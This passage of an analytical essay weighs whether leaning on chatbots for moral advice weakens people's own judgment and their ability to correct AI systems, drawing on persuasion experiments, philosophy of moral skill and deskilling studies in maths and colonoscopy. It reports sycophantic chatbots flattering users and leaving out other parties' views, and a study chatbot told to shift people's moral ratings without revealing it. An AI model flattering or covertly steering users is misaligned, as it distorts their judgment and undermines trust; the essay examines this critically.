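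A person who hears a chatbot agree that she was right isn't quite deferring to it, since she already believed so, but the agreement can make her less likely to reconsider. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which is the same fault as in Ruth's answer about the fridge. Yet some participants called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment flattery had more effect on those who saw the adviser as objective. People also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and were more inclined to come back for advice, so their satisfaction did not show that the advice had considered everyone involved.

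### What is new if human advice works as well?

In most of these experiments, AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice did. In their second experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply more highly, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Krügel and colleagues accept that people were susceptible to moral influence before AI. People have always taken advice from friends, parents and priests with little justification. If that has not ruined their judgment, one can reasonably ask why advice from a chatbot would.

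Part of the answer is that these comparisons are narrower than they sound. Cheng, Lee and colleagues put a human label on text that an AI had written, and Krügel and colleagues attributed ChatGPT's words to a "moral advisor". This shows that the same words have much the same effect whoever people think wrote them, but not that a friend would have used those words. Going by the forum, a friend would often have been less ready to side with the person, and a friend who knows both parties may also notice who is missing from the story. If people follow either source about equally, what each tends to tell them matters even more.

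A chatbot is also always available, while friends go to bed, get bored with a subject or ask why the same problem keeps coming up. Krügel and colleagues think that chatbots worsen an old tendency to defer to advice, mainly by making advice so easy to get. Even if a chatbot's advice is no more persuasive than a friend's, someone who asks it ten times as often will have ten times as many occasions to defer.

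People also seem more willing to hand a moral decision over entirely to an AI than to another person. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. By default, a donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, but participants could switch it to vitamin A supplements for seven. Some groups could also delegate the decision to an AI, and others to another participant. Participants delegated significantly more often to the AI, although surveys generally find that people want humans to make moral decisions. They also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech infer that people adjust their opinion of the AI to justify passing on the responsibility. However, the human alternative was a stranger, so the result does not show that people would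 choose an AI over someone they trust.

Another difference is that a person's friends do not all make the same mistakes. In Wolff's third study, participants received advice from an AI and a human at once. When the two agreed, people mostly followed them. When they disagreed, people went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not by which adviser had given it. Disagreement makes people choose between the answers themselves. If three friends each had a 30 percent chance of overlooking the patients in Ruth's case, and their mistakes were independent, all three would overlook them less than 3 percent of the time. Real friends share some blind spots, so the true figure would be higher, but a chatbot that tends to leave the patients out may do so however many times Ruth asks, and for everyone else with a problem like hers.

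The Russian experiment also suggests that AI may change people's private opinions, whereas a group may change only what they say. Participants on the video call answered aloud and on a private form, and 56 percent of their answers did not match. They were going along with the group in public while keeping their own view. The mismatch was 2.6 percent among those who heard the AI give reasons and 0.8 percent among those who heard only its answers. Venerina and colleagues believe that the AI that gave reasons had changed people's minds. But the mismatch would also be low if people ignored the AI and gave their own view both times, as many of those who heard only its answers probably did. If AI does change private opinion, its influence is harder to undo than a group's, because people who merely go along with a group still know that they disagree.

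### Does the influence last?

Most of these experiments measured people's verdicts within minutes of the advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) followed participants for two weeks. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same event again. For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all eight events again.

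The team had instructed the persuading chatbot to push ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up without revealing this, so it was not giving ordinary advice. It was told to make people more lenient by raising matters such as the motives of the person being judged, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone, and to make people stricter by raising foreseeable harm and those affected. These are real moral considerations, so a participant who changed a rating may have been weighing reasons rather than deferring. The arguments for leniency also resemble the answer Ruth got about Owen, although nobody had told her chatbot to change her mind.

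Ratings that started high fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 of the 47 people had given low ratings to events the chatbot discussed. Those low ratings rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44, and then to 4.67. Average ratings of the events in the neutral condition hardly changed.

These ratings might have moved in the same directions without the chatbot, through regression to the mean. A person who gives an event a high rating, such as an 8, will probably rate it a little lower on another day, because their mood at the time helped make the first rating extreme. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The steady average in the neutral condition doesn't rule this out, because high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose could have cancelled each other out.

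Teng and colleagues answer this objection by splitting the neutral events by whether people had first rated them above or below 5, so that they could compare high ratings with high and low with low. Immediately after the conversation, ratings had moved only for the events the chatbot had discussed. The difference was clearly significant for low ratings (p = 0.008) and barely significant for high ones (p = 0.045). This is decent evidence of an immediate effect, though not necessarily of persuasion. People in the neutral condition had spent the five minutes talking about something else, so they could easily repeat the number they had just given. A chatbot that discussed the events without taking a side would have shown how much people change their ratings just from thinking a case over.

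The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while those the chatbot had lowered held steady. Teng and colleagues attribute the fall to regression to the mean and the steadiness to lasting persuasion. But the neutral ratings may have just taken longer to fall to the same level. If the chatbot lowered one rating from 7.5 to 7 in five minutes, and a similar rating drifted from 7.5 to 7 over two weeks without it, the chatbot would have made no lasting difference. Ruling this out would require comparing the total change from first rating to last in the two matched sets, which the paper does not report. It does report that ratings moved more overall in the persuasion condition after two weeks (p = 0.043), but that analysis pools the neutral ratings, so rises and falls can cancel out again.

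Teng and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days, and suggest that AI may have a more durable influence than humans do. But the two results come from different kinds of experiment, and a fair test would need a human persuader using the same script as the AI.

Even a lasting change in these ratings would be a limited kind of value shift. Guingrich and colleagues count a belief as adopted when it persists and guides a person in new settings, but the participants rated the same eight events each time. Their views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed little and inconsistently. Someone who had become more lenient about favouritism in general would presumably judge a new case of it more leniently and want a lighter penalty. The study makes a lasting value shift plausible, and a larger study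 with better controls could settle whether one occurs.

The evidence for claim 2 is better. AI advice can change people's moral verdicts, at least briefly. In the bridge experiment, about half of those who read ChatGPT's bare advice would have followed it in either direction. Some of that is probably deference, though people who reject absurd reasons or utilitarian advice are still exercising some judgment.

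None of this shows that anyone has lost the ability to judge. Most participants received advice once or in a single session, which is hardly enough to wear down a skill. To detect a loss, researchers would have to compare people who had taken AI advice for months with similar people who had worked through their problems alone, and test what each group noticed in new cases without AI. Participants who forgot the other person's side after reading a flattering reply may only have been responding to a one-sided account, as they might have if it had come from a friend. The people who followed ChatGPT's advice on the bridge dilemma may have been able to reason about the case themselves but not bothered to.

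## Why might moral judgment fade without practice?

Claim 3 is that people who habitually don't bother to work through moral dilemmas gradually become less able to do so, though they lose nothing the first time. People get rusty at Latin and the piano, but moral judgment might be different. Shannon Vallor made the best-known argument that it also needs practice, writing about soldiers almost ten years before ChatGPT.

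### Vallor's argument

*The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire good character much as they acquire a craft. A child learning honesty first tells the truth under the guidance of someone who is already honest. After years of practice she can manage alone, and she knows, beyond the rule itself, whom to be frank with, when, in what way and how far. Aristotle called this ability to find the right response in each new situation practical wisdom. Being good takes more than skill, because a person may know what to do and fail to do it, or do it only for the credit. But a person who means well and lacks the skill will keep getting things wrong.

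Vallor says that, on most theories of expertise, people develop skill in moral judgment by practicing it repeatedly, learning from successes and mistakes, and taking correction from people who already do it well. Machines can remove the opportunities for all three. Vallor imagines a system that defends a government's computer networks and asks a human supervisor for permission to counterattack. The supervisor must judge whether the counterattack is proportionate and aimed at the right target. She needs expertise in such decisions to deserve the authority to overrule the system, but she has had nowhere to acquire it if people no longer make them. Vallor grants for the sake of argument that the machine may judge better than well-trained soldiers do, but this wouldn't make the supervisor any more qualified to overrule it.

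Approving a machine's decisions is poor practice for making such decisions oneself. Some people who supervise automated weapons have only a fraction of a second to use their veto, and others may have to watch dozens of robots at once, so Vallor expects the job to allow less discretion than air traffic control. She doesn't think textbooks can replace the missing practice, and she doubts that simulators have the moral gravity of real decisions.

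Her argument is more convincing about people failing to acquire moral skill than about people losing it. It explains how moral skill forms, so it applies directly to a recruit who has never had to decide whether to fire. Applying it to a veteran requires the further assumption that the veteran's skill will decay once a machine takes over, and some skills last for decades without much use. Güneysu (2026) makes this assumption explicit in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, predicting that autonomous weapons will lead soldiers to slack off and that military ethics will be lost over a longer period.

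The argument does not depend on following Aristotle. Schuster, in *A Deontological Model of Moral Skill*, argues that an ethics of duty also benefits from treating virtue as something like a skill. A person who firmly believes in keeping promises still has to recognise when a remark counts as a promise.

Vallor says that whether technology has this effect depends on how people use it, and that computers have freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. She also mentions the fear in the 1920s that the telephone would ruin people's capacity for moral interaction. AI might even build moral skill, for example by drawing soldiers' attention to morally important features of a battlefield or giving them feedback on how well their habits fit the standards of their profession. In a later paper, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, she says the only acceptable use of AI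 is to support people's own moral and intellectual growth.

### From the battlefield to the kitchen table

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) objects that soldiers do not learn right and wrong mainly from war. His example, one that Vallor herself admires, is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot. In March 1968, Thompson realised that US troops were massacring unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and he landed between the advancing soldiers and the people running from them. Hovd looks to Thompson's earlier life to explain this courage. Thompson grew up in Georgia in a family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around it, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. Hovd concludes that a decent person brings a great deal of moral ability to a new setting and mainly has to learn what is going on there. He adds that civilian control of an army would be hard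 to justify if only war could teach the ethics of war.

Hovd's objection is more reassuring about weapons than about chatbots. A soldier who leaves targeting to a machine can still learn from family, friends and perhaps a church. But a teenager who asks a chatbot about every quarrel with her friends loses some of the kind of experience that, on Hovd's account, prepared Thompson for My Lai.

Rebera and Wood (2025) offer a more recent counterexample, arguing that the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that a soldier's virtues still matter. But a drone pilot may still be deciding what to attack, in which case the technology has removed the danger without removing the practice in making moral judgments.

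Ruth also has an advantage over Vallor's supervisor. She has all evening to think about the chatbot's answer and can argue with it, so she loses the practice only if she chooses to skip it.

People might lose the skill even if they kept making decisions. The Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a plan for a research project led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, describes how deference could leave people with verdicts but not the reasons for them. If an AI replaced a country's high court and announced who had won each case without explaining why, lawyers would study how to predict its rulings, and fewer of them would learn to think about what the law ought to require. The comparison is imperfect because chatbots usually do explain their answers, but people don't learn from explanations they skip. In the bridge experiment, people followed ChatGPT's advice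 just as readily when it came without an explanation.

### Which parts of judgment need exercise?

Moral judgment involves several abilities, and disuse may not affect them equally. To handle the fridge problem well, Ruth had to notice what was at stake, see it from the patients' side, weigh the reasons, trust her conclusion and act on it.

People who consult a chatbot still have to notice some moral problems themselves. Ruth had to see that Owen's log raised a moral question before she could ask about it, but she skipped the next step of asking who else it affected. That habit plausibly needs practice, partly because someone who overlooks a stranger's interests rarely finds out, so she doesn't notice if she starts doing it more often. In *Taking Turing by surprise?*, Delacroix (2018) raises a related concern about whole societies. She thinks that habit and certainty can dull people's capacity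 to be surprised into rethinking how they live, and that "moral muscles" could waste away until people were unable to question their own social practices. A chatbot that regularly pointed out whom the user had forgotten would have the opposite effect.

Seeing things from another person's point of view depends heavily on contact with other people. Drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, Delacroix argues that often only the surprise of encountering another human being stands between us and atrocity. On this account, the danger depends on whether the chatbot replaces that contact. A woman who asks it what her sister meant by a remark, without asking her sister, misses the chance to discover that she was wrong about her. If she then calls her sister, she has lost nothing and may have a better conversation.

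When a chatbot gives someone a moral verdict, it most directly replaces the weighing of reasons. Weighing is also the part of moral judgment most like a procedure, such as long division, which many adults have half forgotten. So it is probably the part most vulnerable to disuse, at least among people who used to do it. Many people have always settled moral questions by intuition, so using a chatbot would not reduce how much they weigh reasons.

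Confidence can fall while ability stays the same. After two years of good advice from the chatbot, Ruth might still think of the patients but assume that it had some reason for leaving them out. The error would then get through just as if she had missed it. Lost confidence ought to be easier to recover than lost skill, because turning out to be right a few times might restore it. A drop in confidence is also sometimes an improvement, since many people are too sure of their moral opinions.

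Acting on a verdict may be the hardest part of moral judgment to hand over. A chatbot can draft the awkward message to a colleague, but it can't refuse to sign a stock check on Ruth's behalf, so she still practises standing her ground. For a user correcting an AI, this ability matters least, because tapping a thumbs-down button takes no courage. It matters more for an auditor who has to tell an employer that a popular model is unfit to release.

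### Right answers without understanding

Even if a chatbot's moral advice were always correct, people might still lose something by taking it on trust. Philosophers disagree about whether they would, in a debate over what they call moral testimony. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) reviews this debate and applies it to AI advisers.

Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is. Similarly, a student can memorise every event leading up to the fall of Constantinople without seeing how those events brought it about. Someone can get moral knowledge from a reliable adviser, but she has to form the understanding herself. If she knows on good authority that she shouldn't steal from a friend but has no idea why, she will struggle with a case that looks different and can't justify her conduct to anyone else.

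Robert Howell, another critic of moral testimony, considers a person who becomes a vegan solely because a philosopher friend says it is right. Her behaviour may be admirable, but it doesn't come from her own character, and deferring has not helped her to develop one. Iskra Fileva is more concerned about the effect on the community. She sees moral reasoning as a job that its members share, and thinks that people who defer often free-ride on those who do the work. She also thinks they make the community less likely to notice when a priest, a parent or a philosopher is wrong. Of these objections, Fileva's is the most relevant to correcting AI values, because a person who merely repeats an AI's verdict adds nothing to the community's ability to check it.

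Moral testimony also has defenders, including Paulina Sliwa, and it is easy to see why someone might rely on a better judge. A man who is furious with his brother has good reason to distrust his own view of who started the argument. If his wife is calmer and usually fair, he should probably take her word for it. If he insisted on working it out himself, he would be putting his own moral development ahead of treating his brother justly. Although Delacroix worries about moral muscles, she accepts that people need authorities to simplify their practical reasoning.

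The defence works only if people can recognise a better judge. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* contrasts two ideas of moral expertise. On the first, an expert reliably does the right thing but need not be able to explain it. On the second, an expert must be able to give reasons. The furious man has spent years watching his wife treat people fairly, whereas a chatbot's users mostly see how well it explains itself.

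Hills and the defenders of testimony could both be right, because deferring can be the best choice each time and still be a bad policy over a lifetime. The furious man may be wise to trust his wife this week. If he defers to her in every dispute for thirty years, he may treat people well throughout and still understand very little about fairness.

### Why correction needs understanding

Someone who only follows good advice may act well but still be unable to correct the adviser. Imagine a wise friend tells Ruth to report Owen, and she does so without understanding why. The patients are as safe as if she had understood. Then someone asks her to review a chatbot's answers about two more colleagues, one who puts new labels on expired stock and one who takes long lunches. Being right about the fridge doesn't help her judge either case. If she understood that strangers were relying on the temperature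 log, she would see that the labels matter for the same reason and the lunches probably don't.

Understanding also affects what a developer can do with her complaint. A developer who learns only that the fridge answer was wrong might train the next model to recommend reporting colleagues more often, and that model would then tell people to report colleagues for taking long lunches. The complaint that the answer ignored the patients is much more useful, because it identifies a fault that could also appear in advice about selling a car with bad brakes, which doesn't involve reporting anyone.

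If Ruth's own verdicts came from the chatbot, using them to check it would only compare its new answers with its old ones. She might find inconsistencies, but she would miss any mistake that it makes every time.

Even a complete set of correct verdicts would go out of date. According to the Australian National University's plan, AI systems learn from past data and reproduce past values, so people will need moral skill to update the systems as norms change. People can't decide whether a new norm is an improvement or just a fashion unless they know what the old one was for.

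Some correction works without understanding. A person may feel that an answer is off long before she can explain why, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But a feeling without reasons is easy to overrule, as OpenAI did with its testers' concerns.

### Why judgment might last anyway

People still get moral practice in everyday life, whatever they ask their chatbots. They have to keep promises, divide the housework and decide whether to tell the waiter that the wine is missing from the bill. Even Green, who takes moral deskilling seriously, says that most of moral life consists of everyday dealings with other people.

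But practice on everyday problems may not keep people ready for hard ones. Green compares moral skill to flying. He says airlines could automate a whole flight, but they use autopilot only for the uneventful stretches so that pilots stay good at taking off and landing. He thinks people can run much of morality on autopilot, since most of us find it easy not to steal, but need their own skill for difficult cases. Someone who takes only her hardest dilemmas to a chatbot loses practice on the cases that require this skill.

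According to the Australian National University's plan, people become able to deal with unfamiliar cases by working through simple ones. If so, easy cases may be worth more than Green's comparison implies, and the small problems that Ruth settles at the pharmacy counter may help prepare her for the big ones. Neither view comes with evidence about moral judgment. Both could be partly true, since small problems might teach her to notice who is affected without making her choose between two serious obligations.

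Another reason for optimism is that much moral judgment is fast. People see that a remark was cruel without going through any steps, and this ability may last as the ability to ride a bicycle does, whereas the steps taught in a first-aid course fade within months. Vallor's own description of virtue supports this, because she says it lets people perceive the right course quickly, without laborious calculation. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle went further and denied that virtues are skills at all, in a 1958 paper on how strange it would be to forget the difference between right and wrong. *Learning to be Moral* replies that virtue does resemble mastery of a skill and that becoming moral takes a significant amount of training. Ryle's point, if it is sound, would reassure us about adults who already know right from wrong, but less so about an eighteen-year-old who has relied on a chatbot instead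 of doing that training herself.

Quick intuition is also poor at catching the kind of error Ruth missed, because it responds to what is in front of a person, such as a friend's worried face or an insult. The patients were strangers and out of sight, so nothing in Owen's situation would prompt a feeling about them. Ruth could stay as alert to cruelty as ever while getting worse at thinking of people she can't see.

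### Can an AI teach moral judgment?

Some philosophers want AI to provide moral practice rather than take it away. Landes and colleagues assess two well-known proposals. In one, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu begin with people's failings as moral agents. A donor may not know how a charity spends his money, may favour a cause at home because it moves him, or may know that he ought to give and still spend the money on himself. The user of their artificial moral adviser would choose a moral framework, and the adviser would recommend actions that fit it and warn of biases that might distort the user's reasoning. Moral experts would set basic limits to rule out plainly immoral advice.

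Such an adviser could well lead people to act better, but Landes and colleagues doubt that it would improve users' moral judgment, since nothing in it prompts them to question the values they began with. Users might even feel that they had done their moral work once they had configured it.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers propose a Socratic assistant that asks users why they hold a view, whether they have a better reason, what they mean by a word and whether two of their claims conflict. It also supplies relevant facts, but it has no set of values to apply. Lara and Deckers want it to help people learn to reason about ethics, so it leaves the decision to them.

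Landes and colleagues favour this second approach because they distinguish authority from inspiration. If Sonja wants to go for a walk, a colleague can tell her that it is raining (authority) or point to the window (inspiration). She learns that it is raining either way, but she sees it for herself only if he points. An adviser that works by inspiration leaves people with something they can use when it is unavailable, whereas one that works by authority does not, because they have only been following instructions.

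Another advantage of inspiration is that its source needn't be reliable. In another of their examples, Sonja is a biologist whose colleague greets her with a running joke about how badly she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A chatbot with poor moral judgment could likewise prompt good thinking, provided the user does the thinking.

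That condition is hard to meet by design alone. A pointed question can work as an instruction, as when a waiter asks whether you are *sure* you want the steak, and a blunt assertion can start a useful argument. So the same chatbot could teach one person and do another's thinking for her. Landes and colleagues admit that moral reflection is tiring and that people may be infuriated to learn that their views are inconsistent. Many users will therefore prefer to be told what to think.

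Research on professional Go players, who improved after seeing how AI programs play, has been cited to show that people can learn from AI. But Go is a favourable case because players who try an unfamiliar move soon find out whether it helps them win. Someone who picks up a new way of thinking about loyalty from a chatbot may never get a clear result, so she could be learning a mistake.

A Socratic assistant also chooses what to ask. Its questions may keep people's moral judgment from fading, but they can pass on a blind spot as easily as answers can. If it had questioned Ruth closely about friendship, fairness and Owen's sick father, but never about who uses the fridge, she would have had excellent practice that evening and still forgotten the patients.

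### Some skills are not worth keeping

People have lost many skills without regret. Hardly anyone in a rich country could run a subsistence farm, and Green considers this partly good because it has freed people for other work. If an AI gave better moral advice than most people could come up with, people might lose the skill of moral judgment too, as they have lost farming and navigation by the stars.

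Vallor argues that moral skill is valuable in itself. She compares it to handicraft. Even if machines could make every beautiful and useful object, we would think it sad if nobody could make one by hand, and she considers moral skill far more important. Landes and colleagues agree, contrasting moral skill with map-reading, which is only a means to an end. Readers who share this view have a reason to preserve moral judgment even if a perfect adviser were available. But the view has no bearing on whether people can correct an imperfect adviser, because a skill can be valuable in itself without helping anyone find errors.

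Correction depends on how mistakes come to light. When a harvest fails, people go hungry, so they can tell something is wrong without knowing how to farm. Many moral errors produce no such sign. A patient who catches a disease after getting a spoiled vaccine will probably put it down to bad luck. A woman who cuts off her brother because a chatbot wrongly called him manipulative may feel mostly relief. It takes moral judgment to see that anything has gone wrong in her case, so people who had lost that judgment would also have lost the usual way of noticing that it was gone.

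Other people can sometimes supply what is missing. The brother may protest, and a friend who never uses chatbots may tell the woman that she has been unfair. She then has to decide whether they have a point, and may well ask the chatbot.

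## Is there evidence that AI use weakens unaided judgment?

If moral judgment needs practice, people who hand their dilemmas to a chatbot for long enough should get worse at judging new cases alone. A good test would compare them with similar people who did not use AI advice, and would measure both groups' unaided judgment before and after, using new cases each time. Without the first measurement, researchers couldn't tell whether people had lost an ability or never had it. Without the comparison group, a decline might only mean that people were bored with the test. The cases would need to be new because people could repeat what the chatbot had told them about cases they had already discussed with it.

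No published study appears to meet this standard, so there is no direct evidence on whether AI advice erodes moral judgment.

Ethics teaching could provide evidence, since some teachers already use chatbots in class. *Integrating large language models into medical undergraduate laboratory course* describes a cell biology course in which medical students could use one of four chatbots, or none, to support their laboratory work and ethical reflection. But the students chose which group to join, so any difference between the groups might only reflect what sort of student likes chatbots. The researchers also studied whether the chatbots helped students understand bioethical values, not whether relying on them weakened the students' judgment.

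### Three months with a robot assistant

The closest study of moral advice is *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), by Tossell and colleagues. They worked with 62 American military cadets, aged 19 on average, during a three-month programme in a military strategy course. They randomly gave 41 cadets a robot assistant with a humanlike face and the other 21 a human assistant. Both kinds of assistant gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats in simulated command exercises.

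At the end, each cadet faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians, through three compromises, to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers. The cadets first answered alone. They answered again after their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which in this dilemma meant sacrificing civilians. They answered a third time after the assistant advised them to minimise civilian deaths instead. The first advice changed the answers of 30 cadets, at almost the same rate for robot and human assistants. Of these, 28 changed their answer again after the second advice, and 16 returned to their original answer.

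Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound" and suggest that people reassert their own values after an AI has swayed them. But the cadets might equally have been following the most recent advice. About a third of them ended up more protective of civilians than they had been before any advice, which is hard to explain as a return to their own values.

Only the cadets' first answer is relevant to erosion, because they gave it without advice. However, they gave it after the three months, and the researchers had no answer from before the course and no group without an assistant to compare it with. The robot and human groups gave nearly the same average answer (2.35 and 2.20 on a five-point scale), but this could happen whether judgment had declined in both groups or in neither. The assistants had also provided operational support rather than moral advice, so the cadets may not have missed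 any moral practice.

Even a measurement before the course would not have helped much. The scale records whose lives a cadet puts first, so a cadet who moved from 2 to 4 would have changed his mind without necessarily losing any skill. Likewise, the changed ratings that Teng and colleagues still found two weeks after a conversation with a chatbot don't necessarily show a loss of skill. The war dilemma also specified who would die under each option, so cadets never had to notice, as Ruth did, anyone the question had left out.

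The cadets' written explanations are mildly encouraging. At most 8 percent said they were just following their assistant. One cadet who moved towards the first advice stopped short of killing only civilians because that "would make me a monster", and another did not trust a computer's morals. After three months of working with the assistant, at least some cadets could still argue against its advice, though we don't know how well they would have argued before.

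### Fractions and reading after the AI has gone

Researchers have tested other skills more thoroughly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, and some participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

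The second experiment repeated the first with a short test beforehand, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each experiment took about 15 minutes. The table shows how people did on the final three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
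|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. But the first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could meet that requirement by copying. After all exclusions, the AI group kept 185 of its 191 members and the group without AI kept only 120 of 163, so the AI group probably retained more people who were weak at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone on problems done without AI, and the gap was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first.

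People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so atrophy can't explain this result. The AI group may instead have missed out on practice. The others had just worked through a series of problems and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. In the second experiment, the final problems were harder than those in the opening test, yet people who had worked without AI did equally well on both. People who had used the AI to get answers did 11 percentage points worse than on their opening test. That drop may reflect harder problems and missed practice rather than any loss of skill.

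Another possible explanation is that participants put in less effort, since they knew that their answers did not affect their pay and that wrong answers carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting quick answers from AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They also think that people who never work through a problem alone don't find out what they are capable of. But they tested everyone immediately after removing the AI, so they can't tell whether the effect would wear off by the next day or build up over months of use.

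In the second experiment, results varied with how people used the AI. The 61 percent of the AI group who said they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the 77 percent in the group that never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the higher score. The few who said they had not used it at all solved 89 percent, well above the group without AI, although both had done the same work. The people who asked for hints may likewise have been better at fractions or more determined to begin with.

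A trial in schools gives better evidence that the kind of help matters. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, while they practised mathematics. Liu and colleagues report that the students later did worse without it, but that a version that guided them instead of giving them answers partly reduced the harm. They also cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates did lastingly worse after coursework with AI. Both trials involved people who were still learning, so they are evidence that people can fail to acquire a skill. They apply more to the eighteen-year-old trainee than to Ruth, who had learned to judge for herself before she had a chatbot.

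### Experienced doctors

To find atrophy, researchers have to study people who already have a skill. The best-known such study is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

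Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648.

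That is a large drop, but other things changed besides the use of AI. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients who had been able to wait may have had fewer adenomas, and doctors may have hurried because they had so many more examinations to do. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The drop remained when they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

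The results of the examinations with AI make it look more likely that the mix of patients changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing doctors using it with unaided doctors whom AI had already made worse. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with or without AI. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

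Even if AI did cause the drop, atrophy is an odd explanation for it. The doctors were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI, so they had not stopped practising. A skill built up over almost three decades would also have had to fade within three months. Budzyń and colleagues make a similar point when they say the doctors' skills are unlikely to have changed for reasons unrelated to AI, because such experienced doctors would not change much in so short a time. They suggest instead that people who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, which describes lower effort rather than lost ability.

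Another reading is that the doctors were paying attention to different things. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, call this skill reallocation. A doctor who expects AI to flag growths might spend less effort scanning each image and more on making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only when institutions let people lose the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also mention research in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying skills. That may be a closer parallel to atrophy, because an autopilot takes over the flying, whereas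 these doctors still had to examine every patient.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. But at least two longer studies are relevant, and neither found a decline.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. The study was not randomised, and since half the rooms had no AI, the doctors probably got plenty of unaided practice.

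*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

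This is the best evidence against deskilling in colonoscopy, but it doesn't rule deskilling out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The less experienced doctors' first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and they might have improved more in that time without AI.

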